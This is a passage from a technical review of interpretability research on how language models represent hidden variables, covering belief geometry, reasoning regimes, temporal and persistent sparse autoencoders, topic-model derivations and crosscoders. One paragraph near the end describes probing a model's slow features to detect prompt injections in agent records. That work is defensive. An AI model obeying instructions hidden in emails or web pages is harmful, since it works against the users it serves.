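For comparison, Levinson also divided the features into random groups. Only three of these survived the geometric screening, and none passed either prediction test. Levinson treats the contrast between five successes and zero as the central result, but three random groups are too few to show much. Someone picking three of the 16 groups blindly would miss all five successful ones 29% of the time. The screening also favors the clustered groups, because the clustering algorithm is designed to collect directions that share a low-dimensional subspace.

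Passing the test also does not show that the weights are probabilities. They combine several features, so they can outperform any single feature whenever useful information is spread across the group. Levinson acknowledges this possibility for 512_181, whose 26 features may cover several overlapping distinctions. Comparing the weights with two or three features at a time would be fairer.

The other main test was steering, in which Levinson pushed the activations towards a chosen corner and a second language model judged whether the continuation matched that corner's label. The test works only if the judge can recognise the labels in unaltered text, and just eight of the 13 candidates met that requirement. All eight had positive scores, from 0.118 to 0.419, but the random groups scored between 0.150 and 0.358. Only 768_596 scored higher than every random group. It was also the only one of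 the five successful predictors that was eligible for steering, so there is no causal evidence for or against the other four.

The corners of 768_596 supposedly represent third-person, first-person and second-person text. Steering worked best between the third-person and first-person corners. The judge recognised second-person text only 7% of the time, although most of the examples near a corner were near the second-person one. Levinson suggests that this corner is a default state. The candidate also failed in the interior, where a mixture of beliefs should matter most. Its weights predicted essentially nothing there, while the best feature had an average $R^2$ of 0.09.

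The corners' names are doubtful too. A single feature supplies 99% of the activity at the "third-person" corner, and its automatic description is "Code-related terms and programming concepts". The main feature at the "first-person" corner supposedly represents charities and donations. Levinson describes the results as preliminary and says that confirming them would require text with reliable labels for the hidden variable.

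### A hidden variable planted in realistic text

Jerpelea obtained such labels by creating the variable. Jerpelea matched each of the eight states of the ring described earlier to a different sparse autoencoder feature of Gemma-2-2B, choosing features that were unrelated to one another. As Gemma generated each document, Jerpelea added the current state's feature direction to the model's activations. At each token, the state stayed the same with probability 0.95 or moved to one of its two neighbours, so each state lasted about 20 tokens on average. A new network with 110 million parameters then trained on 400,000 of these documents without access to the states.

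The added directions never altered the stored activations of earlier tokens, so each new token depended only on the visible text and the current state. Jerpelea could therefore calculate the exact belief about the current state with Bayes' rule, taking each token's probability under a state from Gemma's prediction when steered towards that state. Guesses based on these beliefs were correct 76% of the time, compared with 58% for a linear probe on the new network and 52% for a probe on the control network, whose training text jumped between the same states in no particular order.

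The network trained on the ring has an advantage just after a switch. If a reader is certain of the current state, each neighbour has a probability of 0.025 of being next, compared with 0.007 for every other state in the control text. This factor of 3.5 corresponds to 1.25 nats (units of evidence on a natural-log scale). The steering supplies only 0.05 to 0.1 nats per token, so knowing the ring provides as much evidence as roughly 13 to 25 tokens. Knowing the ring doesn't help before the first switch in a document, and the two networks did equally well there. This pattern is good evidence that the network learned how the states follow one another.

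Jerpelea also located each state by averaging its activations. In layers 9 to 11, the eight averages formed a ring in the correct order. Context mixing alone could produce this ring, because activations just after a switch still contain information about the previous state, which is always a neighbour, and this pulls each average towards its neighbours. When Jerpelea used only text from before the first switch, the ring disappeared from the two main directions of variation.

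A weaker ring remained, with a circle through the states in the correct order accounting for 38% of the variance between the averages, more than any of the other 2,519 orders. The mean across all orders must be two-sevenths, or 29%, because eight points vary in seven dimensions and a circle uses two. In the control networks, the correct order ranked near the middle. The order is therefore probably real, but explains only a modest part of the geometry.

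The experiment shows that a Transformer can learn to track a faint hidden variable in text that is mostly about other things. It leaves open whether natural text contains variables with such simple dynamics.

### A distribution inferred from numbers

Experimenters can also give a pretrained model a prompt whose contents depend on hidden variables. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers, such as "533, 460, 689", drawn from a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation were the hidden variables. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution.

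When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations formed a smooth curve. Varying the standard deviation produced a second curve. Linear probes identified which of nine means had generated a list, with 87% accuracy at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to separate 300 from 350 became less accurate on pairs of means further up the range, so no single direction measured the mean over its whole range.

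These curves mostly represent different confident estimates of the mean, unlike the triangles in the small-network experiments, where most points represent uncertainty. A thousand numbers with a standard deviation of 100 determine the mean to within about 3, so a reader at the end of a long list has almost no doubt about it.

Curvature affects how well interventions work. To change the predicted mean from 300 to 500, Sarfati and colleagues moved the final-layer vector halfway in a straight line towards the average vector for 700. This shifted the mean as intended but made the predicted distribution much too wide. Following the curve instead kept the standard deviation close to 100.

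The task does not require this curvature. A model's log probabilities are linear in its final normalised vector. Averaging the log probabilities of two normal distributions with means of 300 and 700 and a standard deviation of 100 gives a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and the same standard deviation. An ideal model could therefore place the means along a straight line. Llama may not do this because of the final normalisation, or because it predicts very unlikely numbers inaccurately.

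The model's updates also differed from those of a simple Bayesian observer who assumes that the distribution never changes. After 1,000 numbers with a mean of 300, Sarfati and colleagues switched to a mean of 700. The simple observer would average all the numbers, and after 300 new ones would still estimate the mean at 392. Llama's predicted mean moved to 700 much sooner. Its predicted spread widened at the switch and took about 300 tokens to recover. When the distribution switched back and forth several times, the model adapted faster each time, as an observer would after learning to expect switches. Llama's updates may be close to those of an ideal observer who allows for change, but the experiment did not include that comparison.

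Sarfati and colleagues also found that the two hidden variables interact in Llama. Adding the displacement for a new mean to the displacement for a new standard deviation did not reproduce the model's vector when both changed, so the effect of the mean on the activations depends on the standard deviation. The small networks trained on five parallel processes, by contrast, gave each process a nearly separate subspace.

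Dai and colleagues ran a broader test, giving 12 pretrained models sequences from 75 four-state hidden Markov processes. The models' predictions generally approached the Bayesian ones as the prompt grew longer, but no single known algorithm matched their behaviour throughout. In some cases, methods based on a window of recent tokens fitted well, as did a spectral method, which estimates how to update a belief from the frequencies of short token sequences. Near-optimal prediction is therefore weak evidence that a model tracks hidden states. Dai and colleagues also found information in early layers that later computation did not use.

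### Emotions in short stories

Prose has no exact posterior, so in *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) used the model's own answers as a substitute. After each sentence of a short story, they had Llama-3.1-8B rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, fearful or disgusting the story was. They then trained linear probes to predict those ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story without the question. At layer 9, the probes' typical error was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

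Distances between pairs of emotions in the ratings correlated at 0.92 with the corresponding distances in the activations. The correlation was 0.89 for a set of six genres and still 0.71 for a set of arbitrary concepts, which Bigelow and colleagues included because they expected little structure. Much of the agreement therefore does not depend on a coherent set of concepts. Steering the model towards sadness also raised its ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness, and distances in the ratings partly predicted the size of such side effects.

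This is evidence that the model keeps a usable summary of a story's mood as it processes the text. The summary need not be a probabilistic belief, since a rating of 5 out of 10 for sadness could reflect either uncertainty about whether the story is sad or confidence that it is moderately sad. Bigelow and colleagues also chose the concepts in advance, so the method could not reveal an unfamiliar hidden variable.

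### Regimes in chains of reasoning

A switching linear dynamical system makes fewer assumptions about what the hidden states mean. It is a hidden Markov model in which each state, or regime, has its own linear rule for how a vector changes. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, fitted one to the final-layer vectors at the ends of sentences while eight language models worked through problems step by step:

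$$h_{t+1}-h_t=V\big(M_kV^\top h_t+b_k\big)+\varepsilon_t.$$

Here $h_t$ is the vector after sentence $t$ and $k$ is the current regime. The matrix $V$ contains 40 directions, which capture about half the variance. Each regime has its own matrix $M$, offset $b$ and amount of noise $\varepsilon$. For example, the vectors might drift towards a fixed point in one regime and keep moving in the same direction in another.

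The data comprised about 9,800 reasoning traces and 40,000 transitions between sentences. Carson and Reisizadeh first fitted a single linear rule to all the transitions and found that its errors fell into clusters. They used four regimes because statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters favoured four clusters. They interpret the regimes as phases such as breaking down a problem, exploring, combining results and getting stuck in a loop.

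On new traces, the four-regime model predicted the next vector with an $R^2$ of 0.68, compared with 0.51 for the single linear rule. A separate comparison is more informative because it used the same 40 directions throughout, scoring 0.74 with regimes and 0.58 without them. The model also transferred moderately well between tasks. When fitted to Llama-2-70B on arithmetic problems, it scored 0.73 on the same task, 0.65 on another task and 0.48 on arithmetic traces from Mistral-7B.

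The predictive test may be too generous. The regime probabilities should use only the sentences up to $t$, but Carson and Reisizadeh obtained them with the forward–backward algorithm, which normally uses later sentences as well. If the test on new traces also used later sentences, the regime probabilities already contained information about the vector they were supposed to predict. The traces are also short, averaging about four transitions each, so they provide little evidence on how regimes follow one another.

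### Whose regimes?

Labels chosen with knowledge of the outcome can make regimes appear where there are none. Suppose random numbers from a standard normal distribution are assigned to regime A if positive and regime B if negative. Predicting each number with its regime's average, about 0.8 or −0.8, accounts for 64% of the variance even though the numbers are pure noise, and shuffling the labels ruins the fit. A penalty on extra regimes would reject two regimes for this noise, but it might not if the vectors followed one smooth but curved rule, because several straight pieces approximate a curve better than one.

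The number of regimes also changed with the data. Carson and Reisizadeh's main model had four, but they used three (factual, uncertain and misinformed) for traces in which misleading prompts pushed a language model towards false beliefs. The three-regime model predicted with 88% accuracy whether Llama-2-70B would end up accepting the false claim. It could do so even if the network itself didn't have three modes, and Carson and Reisizadeh describe their main model as a parsimonious way to capture more complex behaviour.

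Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) provide stronger evidence in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, where they apply the same method to four pairs of models, each made up of a base model and a version of it trained further for reasoning. In every pair, the reasoning model had more distinctive transitions between regimes. The average effective number of regimes rose from 2.6 to 5.3 in the smallest Qwen model but hardly changed in Llama (4.60 to 4.65). In Llama, the probability of staying in a regime rose from 0.70 to 0.82, which lengthens the average stay from about 3.3 sentences to 5.6.

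Harrasse and colleagues checked whether their fitting method had produced the regimes. They had compressed the vectors with an encoder trained to place neighbouring sentences close together, which could create persistent regimes. When they retrained it on pairs of non-neighbouring sentences, the differences between base and reasoning models remained. Removing the fitting procedure's bias toward long stays in one regime also made little difference. When they shuffled the sentences, the regimes predicted the next vector worse than a single linear rule did. The regimes therefore depend on the order of the reasoning, although shuffling would also destroy a single nonlinear rule.

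Another test kept the fitted rules but shuffled the regime labels, which made predictions much worse. As the noise example shows, this would happen even with artificial regimes. The comparison between models is more convincing, but it is confounded because each model wrote its own reasoning. Reasoning models may switch regimes differently because their text contains more checking and backtracking. Having both models read the same traces could separate the two explanations.

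Harrasse and colleagues also report that transplanting the fitted dynamics of a reasoning model into its base model improved performance on difficult problems. This suggests that the fit captures something useful about the computation, but it does not establish how many regimes there are or where their boundaries lie. The evidence for order-dependent structure in the traces is stronger than the evidence for a fixed set of modes that the network switches between.

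### How context moves a concept

All these methods would be simpler if a change of context moved every word's vector in the same way. A "feelings" context, for instance, might add one fixed vector to "piano", "justice" and "spider" alike. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested this in 23 pretrained models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They placed about 1,000 words in a neutral phrase and in five others that emphasised categories, perception, situations, feelings or general knowledge. For a word $w$ and a context $\tau$, they measured the displacement

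$$\phi(w,\tau)=r(w,\tau)-r(w,\tau_0),$$

where $r$ is the word's vector and $\tau_0$ is the neutral context.

The words moved in different directions and by different amounts. The main direction of variation accounted for only 7% to 15% of the variance in the displacements. More concrete words tended to stay closer to the average direction, with correlations between −0.21 and −0.41. Words with many close neighbours in meaning tended to move less.

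The displacements still had a considerable shared component. By the paper's measure of spread, a typical displacement was 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions in such large spaces are nearly 90 degrees apart. The 7% to 15% figure may not reflect this, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average before measuring variation. Adding one vector for a context is therefore a reasonable first approximation, but it needs a large correction that depends on the word.

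The corrections are partly the same across models. For example, if "violin" moved much like "piano" and "cello" in one model, the researchers would predict its movement in another model by averaging that model's displacements for "piano" and "cello". Such predictions were clearly better than predictions with shuffled weights, so the pattern is not an accident of one training run. But the researchers used only one phrasing for each kind of context, so some of the movement may reflect the particular words. Testing paraphrases would show how much of the displacement comes from the context's meaning.

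## Latent variables fitted across positions

A topic can last for hundreds of tokens, so it should leave traces in the vectors at many positions. How easily a method can find those traces depends partly on how much the vectors share.

An early measure is attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced in 2020. It averages each layer's attention weights with an identity matrix, which represents the residual connection, and multiplies the results across layers. In the "river bank" example, it gives "river" shares of 15% and about 25% at "bank". Rollout ignores the value vectors and feedforward blocks, so it can give a large share to a token that contributed almost nothing.

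*On Identifiability in Transformers* reports that a token's identity often survives mixing. To test this, the researchers trained a map from BERT's deeper vectors back to input embeddings, then checked whether the embedding in the sentence nearest to the map's output belonged to the right token. It did so less often at deeper layers.

Song and Zhong (2023) split each vector into four parts. For text $c$ and position $t$,

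$$h_{c,t}=\mu+p_t+q_c+r_{c,t}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all texts and positions, $p_t$ is the average at position $t$ minus $\mu$, $q_c$ is the average over text $c$ minus $\mu$, and $r_{c,t}$ is the remainder. In GPT-2 and similar models, the $p_t$ vectors traced a smooth curve in a few dimensions, the $q_c$ vectors clustered by topic, and the two sets were nearly perpendicular. But $q_c$ is constant within a text, so if the topic changes halfway through, $r_{c,t}$ absorbs the change.

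These methods date from smaller models. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a vector's variance in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B lies in the space spanned by the vectors before it. With 500 preceding tokens, the share reached 80%. The projection uses the current vector to choose the best combination of earlier ones, so this share does not measure how well the earlier vectors predict it. Some overlap would also occur with unrelated vectors. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, 500 random directions would cover 22% of evenly spread variance, and vectors from an unrelated text would probably cover more, since all texts favour some of the same directions.

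They also estimated how many directions the vectors occupy at each position, across many texts:

$$d_t=\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2},$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the average squared length along direction $i$. Ten equal shares give 10, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.2. The number rose steadily along the text, and it stayed flat when they shuffled the vectors within each text. They conclude that later vectors contain more concepts. The measure can't establish this, because it compares different texts at one position. If each text had exactly one active concept at position 500, drawn from 1,000 equally likely and perpendicular ones, $d_t$ would be 1,000. The rise may only mean that texts start out alike and then diverge.

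### The time assumptions of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) contains a hidden model of how activations arise. For $T$ tokens with activations $x_t$ and feature strengths $z_t$, training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert x_t-Dz_t\rVert^2+\gamma\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(z_t),$$

where $D$ is the dictionary and $R$ is a penalty, such as the sum of the strengths. In Bayesian terms, the squared error is the negative log probability of the activations given the features, assuming Gaussian noise. The penalty is then the negative log of the prior:

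$$P(z_1,\dots,z_T)\propto\exp\Big(-\gamma\sum_tR(z_t)\Big)=\prod_t\exp\big(-\gamma R(z_t)\big).$$

Because the prior is a product, it treats tokens as independent, with the same distribution at every position. The number of active features at a token depends only on $z_t$, so it is also independent across tokens and has the same distribution at every position. Lubana and colleagues prove this for four common kinds of SAE. Of these, only TopK fixes the number exactly. BatchTopK, for example, fixes the average over a batch, so individual tokens can have more or fewer active features.

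A text such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. In Paris, she" breaks both assumptions. A feature for scientific biography should be active on most of these tokens. If it is active on 1% of all tokens, independence implies a 0.01% chance that it is active on two given neighbours, but the true figure is close to 1%. The number of things to represent also grows, from little more than a first name at "Marie" to a person, a birthplace, a new city and a grammatical subject by "she".

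An SAE with the wrong prior can still find persistent features. Cagnetta and Acevedo's SAEs had this prior, and some of their features stayed active for tens of tokens. The prior causes more problems when the limit on active features is tight. Lubana and colleagues prove that if activations near some point vary in $m$ independent ways and the SAE can use only $K<m$ features, it must switch features between nearby points to keep its error low. With $K=1$, each feature covers a line, so covering a flat patch takes a fan of lines. One gradually changing latent variable then looks like several features that activate in turn.

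### Separating the predictable from the new

Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which writes each activation as

$$x_t\approx D(p_t+n_t).$$

An attention layer computes the predictable code $p_t$ as a weighted average of codes for earlier tokens, using the current activation as the query. A standard SAE then encodes the remainder as the novel code $n_t$. The loss is the squared error plus a sparsity penalty on $n_t$ alone, so the method assumes independence over time only for the novel code, an assumption that Lubana and colleagues acknowledge. The term "predictable" is too strong, because the weights in the average depend on the current activation.

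They trained it on a billion tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and less completely on layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. On web text, the Gemma version explained 79% of the variance, the same as a BatchTopK SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's length but explained only 17% of the variance by itself, compared with 66% for the novel part. One possible reason is that a vector common to all tokens adds length without adding variance.

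The most informative test used a latent variable that existed only in the prompt. The researchers placed nine words on a three-by-three grid and gave Gemma a 500-token random walk between neighbouring words. Gemma's predictions came to follow the grid. The predictable codes reproduced the grid's shape clearly, while ordinary SAE codes did so only partly. The researchers then replaced the current word's predictable code with another word's. For four of the nine words, this shifted the model's predictions to the new word's neighbours. Replacing the novel code worked for two of those four, and replacing ordinary SAE codes worked for none. The model therefore seems to use some of the information in the predictable code, although the intervention failed for most words.

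In another test, on 50 synthetic stories with abrupt scene changes, the predictable codes were much more alike within an event than across events. For ordinary SAE codes, similarity within and across events differed little.

The method worked poorly in deeper layers. At layer 26 of Llama, about 81% of the way through the model, the novel part gradually came to dominate the reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues suggest that deep layers discard context that the next prediction doesn't need, in which case an ordinary SAE may suit those layers better. That would fit with feature persistence levelling off in the last quarter of several models.

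Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) got weaker reconstruction in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, where they retrained Temporal Feature Analysis on half as many tokens, with 20 novel features per token. On Gemma it explained 62% of the variance, compared with 73% for BatchTopK. The attention layer also added about 1.07 billion parameters to a dictionary of about 38 million.

### Slow features and fast features

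In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) model each token as depending on the earlier tokens, on high-level variables such as meaning and intent, and on low-level variables such as grammatical gender. In their model, the high-level variables stay nearly constant within a sequence. This resembles a model by Griffiths and others (2004), which combined a hidden Markov model for syntax with a topic model for meaning.

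Their Temporal SAE reserves 20% of its features for the high-level variables. The loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{high}}+\mathcal L_{\text{all}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{contrast}}.$$

The first is the reconstruction error using only the high-level features, and the second is the error using all features. This encourages the low-level features to fill in what the others miss. The third compares the high-level features of neighbouring tokens. If $z_t^{(i)}$ are those features in text $i$ and $s$ is cosine similarity, its main part is

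$$-\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

averaged over a batch. Suppose the batch has four texts. If a token's similarity to its own neighbour is 0.9 and its similarity to the tokens from the other three texts is 0.1, the term is 0.85. If all four similarities are 0.9, it is 1.39. The comparison with other texts stops the high-level features from satisfying the loss by never changing at all.

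Bhalla and colleagues trained the model on layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 16,000 features and an average of 20 active per token. It explained one percentage point less variance than BatchTopK on both models. Automatic descriptions of its features scored slightly worse on Pythia (0.81 against 0.85) and the same on Gemma. But probes recovered the subject of an exam question, and which question a token came from, considerably better from its features than from BatchTopK or Matryoshka SAEs. A Matryoshka SAE has a similar nested dictionary but no contrast between neighbours. Probes recovered parts of speech about as well from its features as from the other SAEs.

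The high-level features also changed less abruptly than the low-level ones, with roughness scores of 0.09 and 0.17 on Pythia. The score is a feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation. When Luo and colleagues trained their own Temporal SAE on the same layer, the order reversed, with scores of 0.18 for the high-level features and 0.11 for the low-level ones. Their results on Gemma agreed with the original. Assigning features to a slow group in advance evidently doesn't guarantee that they will change slowly.

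### A timescale for each feature

Luo and colleagues avoid fixed groups. In a Persistent SAE, an encoder produces an ordinary sparse activation $a_{j,t}$ for each feature $j$, and the feature also has a state that carries over from token to token:

$$h_{j,t}=\lambda_jh_{j,t-1}+(1-\lambda_j)a_{j,t}.$$

The decoder reconstructs the activation vector from the states. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 at one token and zero afterwards. With $\lambda_j=0.9$, its state is 1, then 0.9, then 0.81. With $\lambda_j=0.1$, its state is 9, then 0.9, then 0.09. Each $\lambda_j$ is learned by minimising reconstruction error while limiting the sparse activations to about 20 per token. Its maximum is 0.999. No term in the loss rewards persistence, so $\lambda_j$ should increase only when carrying the feature forward improves the reconstruction.

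Luo and colleagues used the same models and layers as Bhalla and colleagues, and compared the Persistent SAE with BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Temporal SAEs. On Gemma, the Persistent SAE and BatchTopK both explained 73% of the variance, but the Persistent SAE's decoder could use about 560 nonzero states per token, compared with 20 features for BatchTopK. When Luo and colleagues limited both decoders to the 20 largest values, the Persistent SAE explained 69% and BatchTopK 72%.

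All three methods have results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, though the training runs differ, so the figures are comparable only within a row:

| Method | Assumption about time | Variance explained | BatchTopK in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Feature Analysis | Only the novel part is independent over time | 79% | 79% |
| Temporal SAE | A fifth of the features change little between neighbours | 75% | 76% |
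| Persistent SAE | Each feature fades at its own fixed rate | 73% | 73% |

Most of the learned timescales were very short. The median coefficient on Pythia-160M was about 0.13, so a typical feature lost about 87% of its state by the next token. Only about one feature in twenty had a coefficient above 0.45. Five different starting values led to nearly the same distribution. Coefficients were higher in larger models, with a median of 0.34 for Pythia-12B.

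Fast features were easier than slow ones to describe from the passages that activated them most. They often responded to a specific string, such as "U.S. Pat. No.", while slow features responded to broader subjects such as cosmology or ethnic conflict. Slow features were also more likely to activate at punctuation and conjunctions.

### Sparse autoencoders as topic models

A topic is the standard example of a slow latent variable, and an SAE can be derived from a topic model. In latent Dirichlet allocation, the classic topic model, each document has its own proportions of the topics, and each word comes from one topic drawn according to those proportions. Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, represent the whole document as a single vector $v$ and replace the words with contributions to it. Each contribution is a vector of random strength along one topic's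 direction, and $v$ is the sum of the contributions plus noise.

The derivation makes three assumptions. The contributions are very numerous and very small, all contributions from one topic point in the same direction, and the total strengths of the topics are independent given the document's proportions. In the limit,

$$v=Wa+\varepsilon,\qquad a=s\theta,$$

where the columns of $W$ are the topic directions, $\theta$ contains the proportions and $s$ is the total strength. If $a=(6,2,0)$, for example, the total is 8 and the proportions are 75%, 25% and 0%. With an exponential prior on $s$ and a uniform prior on $\theta$, the negative log posterior is, apart from a constant,

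$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\lVert v-Wa\rVert^2+\beta\lVert a\rVert_1.$$

This is the loss of an SAE that penalises the sum of its feature strengths.

The derivation is not fully consistent in its use of $\kappa$, a parameter that controls how closely the topics' actual strengths follow the document's proportions. Girrbach and Akata first take $\kappa$ to be large, so that strengths and proportions match, and then set it to 1 to obtain the final loss. At $\kappa=1$ the match is poor, and two topics with equal proportions would have strengths more unequal than 90 to 10 about 41% of the time. Giving each feature strength an independent exponential prior, with no topic mixture, yields the same loss, so the loss is compatible with a topic model but doesn't require one.

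The derivation supports using SAE features to summarise the themes of a document. Girrbach and Akata merged features into topics and report that these were more coherent than topics from strong baselines, for both text and images. They also conclude that features are themes "rather than steerable directions", which doesn't follow. Whether a direction can steer a model depends on how it affects later layers, and the topic model describes only how the vectors arise. Bhalla and colleagues found that steering with 30 high-level features of a Temporal SAE gave a better balance of effect and coherence than steering with ordinary SAE features.

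The derivation also applies to one vector per document. An SAE trained on token activations gives each token its own proportions, while a topic model shares one set of proportions across all the words in a document. Treating token-level features as topics in the classic sense would require pooling them over positions.

### Recovered or imposed?

A method that assumes slow variables will tend to return slow variables. Luo and colleagues therefore looked for persistence in ordinary BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs first, before adding any assumption about time. They ran the language models on natural documents and on sequences of sentences taken from different documents. For each feature $j$, they measured how far the activation vector still pointed along the feature's direction $\tau$ tokens after the feature was active:

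$$R_j(\tau)=\frac{\mathbb E[d_j\cdot x_{t+\tau}\mid j\text{ active at }t]-\mathbb E[d_j\cdot x_t]}{\mathbb E[d_j\cdot x_t\mid j\text{ active at }t]-\mathbb E[d_j\cdot x_t]}.$$

Here $d_j$ is the feature's direction. A value of 1 means the whole increase remains, and 0 means none does. The decline roughly followed a power law, with an exponent of about 0.32 in natural documents and 0.9 in mixed ones. Under these power laws, the value at lag 16 is 41% of its lag-1 value in natural documents and 8% in mixed ones. The fitting method can't have created this difference, because it was the same for both kinds of text and wasn't biased toward long runs.

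However, a document about cosmology keeps using cosmology words, and each can activate the feature on its own. Even a network without attention could therefore show slower decline in natural documents. The control is good evidence that the text contains lasting latent variables, but it doesn't show that the network carries them from one position to the next.

A second test measured how much earlier feature activations help to reconstruct the current vector. Activations from one token back removed only 0.4% to 0.9% of the remaining error, while activations from unrelated documents removed none. This small benefit is consistent with most learned coefficients being low. When Luo and colleagues forced all features to share one coefficient, it settled at about 0.04, which means almost no memory.

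Much of the smoothness in the slow features comes from averaging. On Gemma, the states of the slowest 1% of features had a roughness score of 0.03, but the sparse activations that fed into them scored 0.26, rougher than an ordinary SAE's features at about 0.14. In a text spliced together from four subjects, the similarity between states was 0.57 higher within a subject than across subjects, compared with 0.03 higher for the same features' sparse activations. The predictable codes in Temporal Feature Analysis also tend to be similar at neighbouring positions because they are averages over earlier tokens.

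Luo and colleagues also tested plain averaging. They took an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and smoothed its features with a fixed coefficient of 0.9. A probe then had to identify the current subject in spliced exam questions, scored so that 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Features available to the probe | Ordinary SAE | Ordinary SAE, smoothed | Persistent SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of features | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
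| All features | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.83 |

With all features available, plain averaging recovered the subject best, but the smoothed features explained at most 33% of the variance. The Persistent SAE's advantage is that it concentrates the subject in about 164 features and identifies them without labels. The 1% row somewhat overstates this advantage, because the probe received the Persistent SAE's slowest features but a random selection of features from the other methods. Learning the coefficients after training an ordinary SAE, and then selecting its slowest features, gave only 0.55 or 0.56, so the benefit depends on learning features and timescales together.

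The learned memory is also too short to explain how long the method can detect a prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in an email or web page. Luo and colleagues had Gemma read records of AI agents that had encountered one. A probe trained on slow-feature states at the end of the suspicious text could still detect the injection, to some degree, up to 350 tokens later, when probes on fast features and ordinary SAEs had fallen towards chance. But the slowest example feature they list for Gemma has a coefficient of 0.918, which leaves 1.4% of a state after 50 tokens and practically nothing after 350. Keeping half after 350 tokens would take a coefficient of 0.998. For features like that one, the signal must come from new activations along the way. The researchers suggest that carried state and renewed activation both contribute. If most of the signal comes from renewed activation,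 the result is more interesting, because Gemma's own vectors would then retain information about the injection or its effects on the later text.

Temporal SAEs offer a cleaner way to look for such a record, since their encoder reads each vector separately. Bhalla and colleagues spliced four unrelated texts together and saw some features stay active after the text that had triggered them ended. Nothing obvious in the new text explained this, so the network had probably carried something forward. This was only one example, and a direct test would place the same passage after many different texts and measure how long the features at identical tokens continue to differ.

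The chosen time structure also influences which variables a method finds. In one variant on Pythia, Bhalla and colleagues contrasted each token with a random one up to about 25 tokens back, instead of with its immediate neighbour. Probes became 11 points better at identifying which question a token came from and 10 points worse at identifying its part of speech, while accuracy on the subject changed by only 2 points. The network's activations were the same in both cases and contained all of this information, so the training objective determined how much of each kind probes could easily read from the features.

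## Latent variables fitted across layers

A topic that lasts for many tokens is also represented at many layers, because each layer adds to the residual stream without erasing what was there. A sparse autoencoder trained on a single layer cannot capture this persistence across layers. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells et al., 2024) compared autoencoder features between neighbouring layers. Many features passed through from one layer to the next. Others were close to logical combinations of earlier features, as a "Paris" feature might combine "capital city" and "France", and some became more specialised.

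Dictionaries trained separately on each layer are hard to compare, because they also vary with the random seed. If a feature at layer 10 has no counterpart at layer 11, the network may have dropped it, or the second autoencoder may have divided up the same information differently. Fitting one set of latent variables to all the layers at once avoids the need to match features between layers.

### One variable, three entries

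Suppose a small network has three layers and a residual stream with two coordinates, and the latent variable is how French a text is, with strength $a$. Layer 1 writes $a$ to the first coordinate. Layer 2 does nothing with it. Layer 3 reads the first coordinate and copies it into the second. The residual vectors after the three layers are

$$(a,0)\ \to\ (a,0)\ \to\ (a,a).$$

Three separate autoencoders would each learn an entry for French, with its own number and description, and the third entry would point 45 degrees away from the other two. Adding up the dictionaries would therefore count a single variable in the network as three features. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) gives this duplication as one reason why diagrams of a model's computation grow to hundreds of nodes.

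A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a sparse autoencoder that reads all the layers together and reconstructs all of them from one shared list of feature strengths $z$. If $x_\ell$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$, then

$$z=\mathcal S\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_\ell E_\ell^\top x_\ell+b\Big)\Big),\qquad \hat x_\ell=D_\ell z+b_\ell.$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and $\mathcal S$ keeps only the strongest features. Each feature has one strength across all layers, but its direction can differ between layers because each layer has its own encoder $E_\ell$ and decoder $D_\ell$. In the example, one feature with strength $a$ and the directions (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) reconstructs all three vectors exactly.

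Because the layers share one strength, a feature that is twice as strong at layer 3 as at layer 1 on one token has the same ratio on every token. If a network amplified "French" in deep layers when translating but weakened it there when summarising, the crosscoder would need at least two features to represent it. The crosscoder also uses deep layers to reconstruct shallow ones, so it describes where a variable appears without explaining how the network computed it.

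The training loss does not determine which layers the encoder uses. In the example, the encoder could take $a$ entirely from layer 1, or take a third of $a$ from each layer's first coordinate. Both encoders give the same $z$ and perfect reconstruction.

### Written to eight layers, read from two

The early work judged how widely a crosscoder feature spread by the length of its decoder direction at each layer. By that measure, features spread roughly evenly over many layers. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, compared this with a measure of what each feature actually depends on. They trained crosscoders on eight middle layers of GPT-2 Small, two Pythia models and Gemma-2-2B, with 16,384 features and an average of 64 active per token. Both measures have the form

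$$c=\frac{\sum_\ell s_\ell}{\max_\ell s_\ell},$$

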